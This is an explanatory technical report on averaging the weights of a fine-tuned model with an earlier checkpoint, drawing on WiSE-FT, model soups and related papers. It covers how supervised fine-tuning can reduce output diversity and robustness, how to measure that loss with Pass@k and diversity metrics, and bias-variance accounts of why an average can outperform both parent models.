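# Averaging Fine-Tuned Model Weights to Recover Diversity and Robustness

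## What fine-tuning can take away and how averaging weights tries to restore it

Weight averaging merges two or more neural networks of the same shape into one by averaging their corresponding weights, the numbers they learn in training. Engineers often apply it to models they have fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular job. Fine-tuning normally makes a model better at that job, but it can also make the model worse in ways the usual test does not detect. Accuracy may fall on inputs unlike the new training data, or a language model may start giving nearly the same answer every time it gets the same question. Averaging the fine-tuned network with the one it started from often restores much of what was lost, and the merged network takes no more compute to run than either original.

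### Basic concepts

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a modern language model has billions of them. Training changes the weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. A checkpoint is a saved copy of every weight at one point in training, and most training runs save several.

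Large models are trained in stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model gains most of its knowledge at this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then starts from the weights of this base model and trains on examples of the desired outputs, such as questions paired with good answers. Image models have the same two stages. OpenAI's CLIP learned in pre-training to match web images with their captions. It can classify pictures without further training by computing which candidate caption (such as "a photo of a lemon") fits a picture best. Researchers call this zero-shot use.

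The last layer of a classifier or a language model produces one raw score, or logit, for each option: each category in the one case, each token in the vocabulary in the other. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the score of option $i$ and $T$ for the temperature,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Three options with scores 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. These flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2 and sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, but the ranking never changes. A language model writes text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random from such probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating with new probabilities. The same question can therefore produce a different answer on each attempt, and the answers vary more at higher temperatures. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches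 greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token.

### Two things that can go missing

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned all the weights of a large CLIP model on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet's test photographs rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet Sketch, a set of sketches, fell from 60.9% to 57.9%. A difference between the data a model trained on and the data people use it on is called a distribution shift. The loss is smaller than the gain, but anyone who tested only on photographs would have missed it, and the original model would have been better for someone who needed to classify sketches.

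The language model case is less intuitive. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B, Meta's eight-billion-weight language model, on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset of competition mathematics and held back 500 for testing. The model had to answer directly, without any working, so its single-attempt scores are low. In the table, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

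| Epochs of fine-tuning | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

As training continued, a single answer became steadily more likely to be correct, but a batch of 256 answers became steadily less likely to contain a correct one. The later model's batches held more correct answers on average, about 19 at a Pass@1 of 7.4% compared with about 11 at 4.4%. However, these answers were concentrated on fewer problems. This is a disadvantage when software can check the answers, as unit tests do for code and proof checkers do for formal mathematics, because one correct answer in the batch is then enough and additional ones don't help.

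Chen and colleagues give a toy example with two problems. One model always solves the first problem and never solves the second. Another has a 10% chance of solving each. On a single attempt, the first model scores 50% and the second 10%. With more attempts, the first model stays at 50%, while the second overtakes it at the seventh attempt and passes 99% before the fiftieth. They attribute the real model's behaviour to overconfidence. Over the four epochs, it put more and more probability on its most probable answer to each test problem, and by the end only a small portion of its highly confident answers were correct. This concentration on one answer or one line of reasoning is called diversity collapse.

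The pattern also shows up when models write out their reasoning. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a six-billion-weight GPT-3 model for 100 epochs on GSM8K, their set of grade-school word problems. With one guess per problem, the solve rate kept improving almost throughout. With 100 guesses, it peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. They needed varied solutions for a later stage of their method, so they used a model trained for only two epochs, even though longer training would have improved single-guess accuracy.

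It is debatable how general the collapse is. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of showing it examples. It found no consistent collapse at 5 or 10 samples, and where Pass@k fell, Pass@1 tended to fall too. This does not contradict the earlier findings, since it concerns a different kind of training and far fewer samples. One of the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had also already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison could not detect any diversity lost at that stage. Still, the result is a good reason to measure the loss in one's own model before trying to repair it.

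### The averaging formula

Write $\theta_0$ for the full list of starting weights and $\theta_1$ for the full list of fine-tuned weights. The averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The mixing share α, between 0 and 1, is always the share of the fine-tuned (or later) model. At α = 0 the result is the starting model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one.

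Suppose a network had only two weights, which were 0.20 and −0.50 before fine-tuning and 0.60 and −0.30 after it. At α = 0.5, the averaged weights are 0.40 and −0.40. At α = 0.25, they are 0.30 and −0.45, which is closer to the original weights. For a real model, averaging applies the same calculation to each of its billions of weights. This involves no training, so trying ten values of α only requires ten rounds of testing.

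Wortsman and colleagues named the method WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. Their even mixture of the two CLIP models scored 86.8% on photographs and 64.7% on sketches, better than either model alone on both. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses a checkpoint from early in fine-tuning as $\theta_0$ instead of the pre-trained model. Its δ is the share of the early checkpoint, so α = 1 − δ. The two conventions agree for the even split used in most of the paper's experiments, but copying a δ of 0.2 into code that expects α would give the early checkpoint 80% of the weight instead of 20%.

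There is no reason to expect weight averaging to work on arbitrary networks. A network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second returns its input unchanged whether both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging these two versions makes both weights 0, so the output is always 0. Something similar happens in full-size networks. Wortsman and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that averaging two networks trained separately from random starting weights gives a classifier no better than chance. Fine-tuned models mostly avoid this because they share a starting point and have not moved far from it.

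### Averaging weights compared with averaging predictions

An older way to combine models is an ensemble, which runs all of them on the same input and averages their outputs. An ensemble of k models needs k times the computation of a single model each time it is used, and memory for k sets of weights, whereas averaging the weights produces one network of the ordinary size.

The two procedures generally give different answers because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. The two-step network above multiplies its input by −0.10 with the starting weights 0.20 and −0.50, and by −0.18 with the fine-tuned weights 0.60 and −0.30. The ensemble therefore multiplies by −0.14, while the network with averaged weights multiplies by 0.40 × −0.40 = −0.16. Moving both sets of weights halfway towards their mean shrinks this gap from 0.02 to 0.005, a quarter of what it was. Izmailov,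 Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, show that in general the gap shrinks with the square of the distance between the models, while the difference between the models' own predictions shrinks only in proportion to that distance. So for models that lie close together, averaging weights approximates the ensemble with less computation. If fine-tuning changed only the final linear layer, averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the raw output scores.

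On real models, averaging weights and ensembling perform fairly similarly. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times with different training settings. Averaging the weights of all 72 models gave 79.97% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.19% for an ensemble. On five test sets with distribution shifts, the averaged weights did better, with 51.45% against the ensemble's 50.77%. A more selective average, which adds a model only if it does not lower accuracy on held-out data, reached 81.03% on ImageNet, closing most of the gap with the ensemble.

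### A short history

Weight averaging began in the theory of optimisation. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, takes noisy steps, so its successive positions (the iterates) jitter around the best point without settling on it. Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990 proposed using the mean of the iterates instead, according to *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025). Polyak and Juditsky showed in 1992 that no stochastic gradient method converges faster, though their proof needs a convex problem, one whose loss surface is a single bowl. Neural networks do not satisfy that condition, and averaging was a minor trick there until Izmailov and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging in 2018. They averaged checkpoints from late in one training run, with steps large enough to keep the weights moving, and gained 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on ImageNet. WiSE-FT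 (2021) instead averaged a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which combined two networks that had seen different data. Model soups (2022) combined many models fine-tuned from one starting point. In 2025 Dang and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to language models that reason through mathematics problems, and found that mixing an early and a late checkpoint raised both Pass@1 and Pass@k. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, tried a blunter variant that resets a chosen range of layers to their pre-trained weights and leaves the others unchanged. In the notation above, α is 0 in the chosen layers and 1 everywhere else.

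### Two meanings of "variance"

Papers on this subject explain the benefits of averaging by saying that it reduces variance, and they mean two different quantities.

Dang and colleagues estimate a model's Pass@1 on each test problem and compute the variance of those values, which this report calls variance across problems. In the toy example from Chen and colleagues, the model that always solves one problem and never the other has Pass@1 values of 1 and 0, so its variance is 0.25, the largest possible. The model with a 10% chance of solving each problem has a variance of 0. High variance across problems is bad for Pass@k because it means the model has little chance of solving some problems, however many answers one samples.

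In the classical statistical sense, variance is how much the prediction for one input varies around its average when training is repeated with a different random seed, other settings or a fresh sample of data. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) use the word in this sense in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, where they show that averaging M models divides the variance by M but adds a term that grows with the covariance between the models' predictions.

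Variance across training runs and variance across problems do not determine each other. If ten training runs all produced the same model, which always solved the first toy problem and never the second, variance across runs would be 0 but variance across problems would be 0.25. If instead one run produced a model with a Pass@1 of 0.3 on every problem and another produced a model with 0.7 on every problem, neither model would have any variance across problems, but there would be variance across runs. Evidence that averaging lowers one variance is therefore not evidence about the other.

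"Bias" also means different things in different papers. Dang and colleagues use it for the mean error, which is one minus Pass@1 averaged over the test problems. Ramé and colleagues use it for the gap between the correct output and the average prediction over training runs. "Diversity" can mean either the variety among one language model's sampled answers or the disagreement among several models to be averaged.

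## Measuring how much diversity has been lost

When software can check the answers, measuring the loss means comparing Pass@k for the fine-tuned model and an earlier checkpoint, at the value of k that people will use. Open-ended writing has no correct answers, so Pass@k doesn't apply and the choice of measure matters more.

### Estimating Pass@k

Write ρ for the Pass@1 on one particular problem. If the model samples k answers independently, the probability that all of them are wrong is $(1-\rho)^k$, so

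$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-\rho)^k$$

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so Pass@k for a whole test set has to be computed for each problem and then averaged. Averaging Pass@1 first and putting the average into the formula often gives a much higher number. For example, the Llama-3-8B model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on MATH had an average Pass@1 of 4.4% after one epoch and 7.4% after four. If every problem had had exactly that Pass@1, 16 samples would have solved 51% of the problems after one epoch and 71% after four. The actual figures were 30.0% and 22.9%. The gap reflects how unevenly the correct answers are spread over the problems, so comparing the two figures is a quick way to spot uneven coverage in published results that give only averages.

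Dang and colleagues sample 100 reasoning traces (the written-out working plus the final answer) for each test problem. They estimate ρ as the fraction of traces that reach the correct answer and compute Pass@k from the formula, so one set of 100 samples covers every value of k. Most of their experiments use two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned for 10 epochs on 30,000 rephrased versions of GSM8K and MATH training problems. They sample at a temperature of 0.8 and exclude the least likely tokens at each step. These sampling settings also affect diversity, so they need to be the same for every checkpoint in a comparison.

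There is a catch in the procedure. ρ is only an estimate, and putting an estimate into a curved formula introduces a bias. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give an estimator without this bias. If c of n samples are correct, and n is at least k, it is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible batches of k, drawn from the n samples, that contain no correct answer. With five samples, one of them correct, and k = 2, six of the ten possible pairs miss the correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. The simpler formula gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

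The simpler formula always underestimates on average, by an amount that depends on k. For a problem with a true ρ of 0.01 and n = 100 samples, the error at k = 4 is less than a tenth of a percentage point. At k = 32, the formula gives about 0.24 on average when the true value is 0.28, and at k = 100 it gives 0.47 when the true value is 0.63. There is no error when ρ is exactly 0 or 1. The bias usually lowers the more diverse model's score more, because that model has many problems with a small chance of success, so a comparison based on the simpler formula tends to understate the loss of diversity. The unbiased version is worth using for k above about 30, and it needs no additional samples as long as k does not exceed n.

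### Answer, operation and semantic diversity

Pass@k does not reveal whether the samples themselves have become more alike. Dang and colleagues check this directly with three measures, again on 100 traces per GSM8K problem:

- Answer diversity is the number of different final answers divided by the number of traces.
- Operation diversity is the number of different sequences of arithmetic steps, divided by the number of traces. GSM8K solutions consist of simple steps such as 5 + 3 = 8, so a program can extract the sequence from the text.
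- Semantic diversity comes from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Dang and colleagues average the cosine similarity over pairs of traces. Similarity is high when diversity is low, so it's worth checking which way round a plot runs.

Diversity fell on all three measures as SFT of Gemma-2-2B went on. The drop in operation diversity is the most informative because it shows that the model was converging on a single line of reasoning for each problem. A model could converge on one answer and still reach it through different reasoning.

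None of the three measures accounts for correctness. A model that answers a problem correctly 100 times out of 100 has the lowest possible answer diversity, and there is nothing to repair. But diversity can start to fall before Pass@k does. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a broad set of maths, science and coding questions and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition paper with 30 problems. Over five epochs, the number of distinct answers fell while Pass@16 and Pass@32 kept rising, though more slowly. With so few problems, this is weak evidence, but tracking both quantities requires no extra samples.

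### A bound from the mean error and the variance

The same samples also give the mean error and the variance across problems. Dang and colleagues prove that these two numbers together limit how high Pass@k can be.

Let $e = 1-\rho$ be the error on one problem, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over all problems. The mean Pass@k is then $1-\mathbb{E}[e^k]$. Rewrite $e^k$ as $(e^2)^{k/2}$. For k of 2 or more, raising a number to the power k/2 is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so

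$$\mathbb{E}[e^k] \;\ge\; \left(\mathbb{E}[e^2]\right)^{k/2}$$

The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, and e has the same variance as ρ because each is one minus the other. Substituting gives

$$\text{mean Pass@}k \;\le\; 1-\left(\text{mean error}^2+\text{variance across problems}\right)^{k/2}$$

At k = 2 the power is 1 and the two sides are equal. Above k = 2 the right-hand side is only an upper limit. (At k = 1 the inequality runs the other way, so the bound is no use there.)

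Suppose a test has ten problems. Model A solves six of them with probability 0.9 each and never solves the other four. Model B solves every problem with probability 0.5. Model A has a mean Pass@1 of 0.54, so its mean error is 0.46. The variance of its Pass@1 across problems is 0.6 × 0.9² − 0.54² = 0.194, and the bracketed term in the bound is 0.46² + 0.194 = 0.406. For Model B, the mean error is 0.5, the variance is 0, and the bracketed term is 0.25.

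| k | Model A, Pass@k | Model A, bound | Model B, Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | – | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.594 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.835 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning from B to A would gain 4 points on a single attempt but lose 16 points on two. This follows from the terms in the bracket, because the squared mean error falls by 0.04 while the variance rises by 0.19.

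For larger k, the bound is nearly useless as an estimate. At k = 16 it allows Model A a score of 0.999, but A can never score above 0.60 because it has no chance of solving four of the problems. For large k, Pass@k depends almost entirely on how many such problems there are, which can't be determined from the mean and variance. (Model B's bound is exact at every k, since all its problems have the same ρ.) So it's better to compute Pass@k directly and use the mean error and variance to understand why it changed.

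A histogram of the per-problem error is even more useful. In Dang and colleagues' histograms for Gemma-2-2B on GSM8K, the average error moves towards 0 as SFT goes on, but the problems also cluster near errors of 0 and 1. Diversity collapse would produce this pattern, because if nearly all the samples for a problem give the same answer, the model's Pass@1 on it is close to 1 when that answer is right and close to 0 when it's wrong.

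High variance alone doesn't prove collapse, though. Any model has some variance because test problems differ in difficulty, so the change from the earlier checkpoint is what matters. Small samples also inflate the measured variance. With 10 samples per problem, Model B's variance would come out at about 0.025 from sampling noise alone, even though its true variance is 0. With 100 samples, it would come out at about 0.0025.

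### Why more training moves a model towards A

Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for SFT, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the reference answer. It keeps falling as that probability approaches 1, so a model that already ranks the reference answer first can still lower its loss by becoming more confident.

Dang and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a model simple enough to analyse, a linear classifier that sorts points into two classes. It computes a weighted sum of a point's 1,000 coordinates, using one weight per coordinate, and the sigmoid function turns this score into a probability. With so many weights, training soon classifies every training point correctly. From then on, multiplying all the weights by a factor above 1 lowers the training loss without changing any predicted class. Earlier work they cite proves that gradient descent will keep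 increasing the weights in this way indefinitely, so their size (the norm) grows without limit.

Suppose a classifier scores one test point at +1, on the correct side, and another at −1, on the wrong side. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.73 for the first and 0.27 for the second. If the weights grow fivefold, the probabilities become 0.993 and 0.007. Mean Pass@1 stays at 0.5, but mean Pass@4 drops from 0.85 to 0.51. In the experiment, on 400 test points, the weight norm rose steadily, the Pass@1 values of individual points clustered near 0 and 1, and Pass@k fell while average Pass@1 still improved.

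Dang and colleagues think that something similar is likely in large reasoning models, but the classifier doesn't establish that. Scaling up the classifier's weights is equivalent to lowering the temperature, so raising the temperature would completely undo that part of the damage. A language model has many layers, and there is no reason to expect that raising the temperature would fully reverse its losses.

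Memorising answers is the other suspected cause. Each training problem usually comes with one worked solution, and the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on that solution, word for word. According to Cobbe and colleagues, training repeatedly on the same problems made their model overconfident and worsened its calibration, so its samples covered fewer of the possible solutions. Its loss on test problems began to get worse early in training, long before its single-guess accuracy stopped improving, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

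Repetition can't be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues took batches of problems that their model had not yet seen, grouped them by difficulty, and calculated whether a training step on each batch would help or harm performance when the model is sampled many times. Early in training, problems of every difficulty helped. Near the end of the first epoch, the second-easiest level no longer helped and the easiest level did harm. The model could not have memorised these problems. More likely, it could already solve most problems of that kind, so training on them mainly made it more confident. Someone who finds a loss of diversity might therefore check how much of the training set the starting model could already solve.

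### How much of the loss is only lost errors

Base models produce many wrong answers, which tend to be varied. Training that removes them will lower any measure of diversity that ignores correctness, but this part of the lost diversity is not worth recovering.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separate the two effects in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They study the seven-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, a family of open models with a published checkpoint for each stage of training. They sample 16 outputs per prompt and compute semantic diversity across all of them, then across only the correct ones. If diversity drops as much among correct outputs as among all outputs, the narrowing is real and not just a result of the model giving fewer wrong answers.

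The share of the diversity drop that remained among correct outputs varied greatly by task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, and 57–64% on maths problems. On two sets of short programming problems, it was 38% for MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval, where nearly all the lost diversity consisted of programs that did not work.

Diversity among correct answers is useful even when software can't check them and a majority vote must choose the final answer. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that both scored about 49% on algebra problems. The model whose correct answers were twice as diverse gained 15% from a majority vote over 16 samples, while the other gained 7%.

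They also found that the training data strongly affects the loss. One version of Olmo 3, trained on reasoning traces from only two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity during SFT, averaged over 15 tasks. Another, trained on examples from more sources, ended SFT 38% below the base model. The comparison is confounded because the second version started from the first one's weights after SFT, and so regained some of the diversity the first had lost. But the result does mean that the number of epochs is a poor guide to the size of the loss.

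### Measures for open-ended writing

Stories, jokes and recommendations have no correct answers to check. Counting the different words and phrases in the samples can be a badly misleading measure of their diversity, because the wording can become more varied while the content becomes more alike. On a set of creative-writing prompts, the fully trained reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 0.80 on such a count, up from 0.23 for the base model, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

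Embeddings catch this case, but they can still miss differences that matter to a reader or pick up ones that don't. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so the same plot with new character names counts as a repeat. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human label on 79 of the remaining 100. For each prompt, they draw ten answers and report the number of distinct ones.

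Because nonsense can also be distinct, they add a second score, utility, which combines novelty with quality. Each new answer earns a quality rating from 1 to 10, a repeat earns nothing, and later answers count for less because a reader may have stopped asking:

$$\text{utility}=\frac{n_1u_1+p\,n_2u_2+p^2\,n_3u_3+\dots+p^9\,n_{10}u_{10}}{1+p+p^2+\dots+p^9}$$

Here $u_i$ is the rating of answer i, $n_i$ is 1 if that answer is new and 0 if it isn't, and p is the chance that the reader asks for another answer, set to 0.8. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores only 2.24 out of 10, while ten different answers rated 3 each would score 3. Whether this is the right balance between quality and variety depends on the product, and p is easy to change.

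Semantic entropy is another measure. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, ask models for stories that begin "Once upon a time". A language model then labels each story with a single word for each of eight attributes, such as genre, location and the main character's name. For each attribute they compute the entropy of the labels, which is 0 if every story has the same label and 3 bits if the stories divide evenly among eight labels. They then average the eight entropies. This method works well for many samples from one prompt, and the separate entropies show which attributes have narrowed. For example, a model may vary its settings but always use the same main character.

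For reasoning, the main measure should be Pass@k, with the histogram of per-problem error to explain it. The diversity of correct answers should also be measured if a majority vote will choose among them. For writing, a count of distinct answers or semantic entropy is a better choice, always reported with a quality score. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) also finds that SFT narrows outputs across several model families. It matches measures to tasks in a similar way, though it uses word overlap for some writing tasks.

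### Larger models can lose more

Zhang and colleagues found signs that larger models give less varied answers, even though they have learned more in pre-training. Out of ten answers, the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 gave on average 5.66 distinct ones at two billion weights, 3.25 at nine billion and 3.03 at 27 billion. The average for the Llama 3 models fell from 6.74 at one billion to 2.49 at 70 billion, then rose slightly to 3.20 at 405 billion. There are exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which gave more distinct answers than the smaller GPT-4o mini. All of these models had been through post-training, so the figures can't show whether post-training or size is responsible.

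Springer and colleagues settle that point by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion weights and Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion. The semantic entropy of the stories rises with size in the base models but falls in the tuned versions, so the gap widens. Different prompts, such as asking the model to brainstorm ideas first or to write up to 32 different stories at once, narrow the gap but don't close it. With these prompts, the tuned models' diversity still falls with size, except that Llama's stays roughly constant when it writes several stories together.

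The companies that release these models do more to them than SFT, which makes it hard to say how much of the trend SFT causes. Springer and colleagues also pre-trained three small models of their own and applied only SFT. Semantic entropy fell by 1.38 (from 8.24 to 6.86) at 0.6 billion weights, by 1.83 (from 8.47 to 6.64) at one billion and by 1.68 (from 8.56 to 6.88) at 2.5 billion. The two larger models lost more than the smallest, but the one-billion model lost the most and the range of sizes is narrow, so the evidence for the trend comes mostly from the released models.

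Larger models may lose more diversity because they are better at copying how narrow their fine-tuning set is. The models that fitted the fine-tuning data most closely, judged by their loss on held-out examples, were the least diverse, and larger models can fit it more closely. Training on more examples also lowered diversity. In a controlled test, the largest model went through ordinary SFT on about 200,000 short stories with either 5, 14 or 48 possible topics, and the variety of topics in its own stories followed the variety in the data. Testing a recipe only on a small model is therefore risky, because it could show a mild loss of diversity at one billion weights and a severe one at 70 billion.

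## Why an average of two models can beat both

When Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of the two CLIP models equally, the result beat both models on photographs and on sketches. Researchers have offered three main explanations for why an average can beat both models instead of landing between them. Averaged weights behave much like an ensemble, averaging cancels some of the accidents of individual training runs, and combining models that make different mistakes can correct those mistakes. These explanations are mostly compatible, since the first describes what weight averaging computes and the other two give reasons why an ensemble should do well.

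### Averaged weights as an approximate ensemble

Pick one input and one of the network's output scores, and write $f(\theta)$ for that score as a function of the weights. Let $d=\theta_1-\theta_0$ be the difference between the parents. Seen from the averaged weights $\theta_\alpha$, the starting model lies a step of $-\alpha d$ away and the fine-tuned model a step of $(1-\alpha)d$. A Taylor expansion estimates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. With $g$ for the slopes at $\theta_\alpha$ (the gradient) and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives at the same point,

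$$f(\theta_0)\approx f(\theta_\alpha)-\alpha\,g^\top d+\tfrac12\alpha^2\,d^\top H d$$

$$f(\theta_1)\approx f(\theta_\alpha)+(1-\alpha)\,g^\top d+\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2\,d^\top H d$$

An ensemble with the same shares multiplies the first line by $1-\alpha$ and the second by $\alpha$, then adds them. The slope terms cancel, because one becomes $-\alpha(1-\alpha)g^\top d$ and the other $+\alpha(1-\alpha)g^\top d$. The curvature terms add up to $\tfrac12\alpha(1-\alpha)d^\top H d$. Moving everything to one side gives the gap between averaging the weights and averaging the outputs:

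$$f(\theta_\alpha)-\big[(1-\alpha)f(\theta_0)+\alpha f(\theta_1)\big]\approx-\tfrac12\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d^\top H d$$

For a real model, $H$ would have billions of rows, but the formula uses only $d^\top H d$, a single number measuring how sharply the score curves along the straight line between the parents. The gap is widest at an even split, where $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.25, and shrinks to about a third of that at $\alpha = 0.9$. Ramé and colleagues prove a version for any number of models using the same cancellation of slopes.

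The two-weight network from the first section makes a good check. Its output is the input times the product of its weights, which went from 0.20 and −0.50 to 0.60 and −0.30, so $d$ is (0.40, 0.20). For an input of 1, $d^\top H d$ is 2 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.16, and the predicted gap at an even split is −½ × ¼ × 0.16 = −0.02. That is exactly the difference between the −0.16 and the −0.14 in the first section. (The match is exact because this network's output has no third derivatives.)

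In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) expand a two-layer network around its pre-trained weights and find that averaging weights and averaging outputs differ only in the term that multiplies the two layers' changes. In the toy network, fine-tuning shifted the output by −0.16 through the separate effects of each weight's change and by +0.08 through the joint effect of the two changes. An even ensemble with the starting model keeps half of both. Averaging the weights also keeps half of the −0.16 but only a quarter of the +0.08, because it halves both factors in the product. Effects that require several layers to change together therefore shrink more under weight averaging than in an ensemble.

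If fine-tuning changed only the last linear layer, there are no such joint effects and $d^\top H d$ is zero, which is why the two procedures then give identical scores. Turning those scores into probabilities shows what the mixture does. The softmax takes the exponential of each score, and the exponential of a weighted sum is a product of powers, so

$$p_i=\frac{p_{0,i}^{\,1-\alpha}\;p_{1,i}^{\,\alpha}}{\sum_j p_{0,j}^{\,1-\alpha}\;p_{1,j}^{\,\alpha}}$$

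Here $p_{0,i}$ and $p_{1,i}$ are the probabilities that the starting and fine-tuned models give to option i. The numerator is a weighted geometric mean, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Raising the temperature to 1/α is the special case in which the starting model rates every option equally.)

A geometric mean gives less weight than an ordinary mean to options that have a very low probability under either model. Suppose the starting model gives an option a probability of 25% and the fine-tuned model gives it 0.01%, with the rest going to one alternative. The ordinary mean is about 12.5%, but the geometric mean is about 0.6% after renormalizing, which is 57 times the fine-tuned model's figure. Averaging brings back an answer that fine-tuning suppressed, but the answer appears much less often than it would if one of the two models were picked at random for each question.

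The approximation is fairly accurate on real models. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned 20 image classifiers from a shared pre-trained network and tested them on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections in which the test images differ in style or source from the training images. When the runs shared a classifier trained in advance, averaging the weights of all 20 gave 67.6% accuracy and an ensemble gave 67.2%. With a random starting classifier, averaging gave 66.8% and an ensemble gave 67.1%.

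So averaged weights inherit most of an ensemble's benefits, but that doesn't explain why averaging two models' outputs should beat both models. It also can't explain why averaged weights sometimes do better than the ensemble they approximate, as the 72-model soup did under distribution shift.

### Cancelling the accidents of training runs

Training involves many arbitrary choices, such as the order of the examples and the exact learning rate, and each run's errors depend partly on them. If the accidental errors differ from run to run, an average has smaller ones. Ramé and colleagues work this out for models scored by squared error. Their bias and variance are the classical ones from the first section, taken over many repetitions of the training procedure. The covariance is the average product of two runs' deviations from the average prediction, so it is high when runs tend to err together.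 For a model whose weights are the average of M runs, the expected error is

$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}+O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

averaged over the test inputs. The last term, which they call locality, grows with the squared distance between the individual models and their average. It is the price of averaging weights instead of outputs, and it comes from the same curvature as the gap derived above.

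If each model has a variance of 4 and each pair has a covariance of 1, then, leaving bias and locality aside, one model has an error of 4 and an average of two has an error of 4/2 + 1/2 = 2.5. The error is 1.75 with four models and 1.15 with 20, and it never falls below the covariance of 1, however many models are averaged. If the runs were all identical, the covariance would equal the variance and averaging would gain nothing, which is why Ramé and colleagues want varied runs. They compared averages of up to 60 models from separate runs with averages of up to 60 checkpoints from one good run. The two performed equally well at first, but the separate runs gradually did better as more models were added.

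Averaging sibling runs does not reduce bias. The runs come from the same procedure, so they all have the same expected prediction, and so does their average. If the procedure tends to produce models whose predictions are 3 too high, averaging a hundred of them will also give a prediction that is 3 too high.

WiSE-FT is a different case because its parents are not siblings. The starting model learned from other data, and its systematic errors can point elsewhere. Write $b_0$ and $b_1$ for the two biases and treat the published starting model as fixed, so that only fine-tuning is random, with variance $v$. The same algebra then gives an expected error of

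$$\big((1-\alpha)b_0+\alpha b_1\big)^2+\alpha^2 v$$

again before the locality term. Suppose the fine-tuned model has a bias of 1 and a variance of 4, for an error of 5, and the starting model has a bias of −2, for an error of 4. The even mixture has a bias of −0.5 and a quarter of the variance, so its error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Had the starting model erred in the same direction, with a bias of +2, the mixture would have had an error of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. That still beats both parents, but only because the variance shrank. With no variance to shrink and both biases on the same side, the mixture's error would be 2.25, between the parents' 1 and 4. That is the compromise one would naively expect.

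This account also explains why the gains tend to be larger on unfamiliar data. Ramé and colleagues prove, for an idealised very wide network, that the variance grows as the test inputs move away from the training inputs. Intuitively, training constrains a model's predictions more near the training data than far from it, so different runs disagree more on unfamiliar inputs and there is more variance for averaging to remove.

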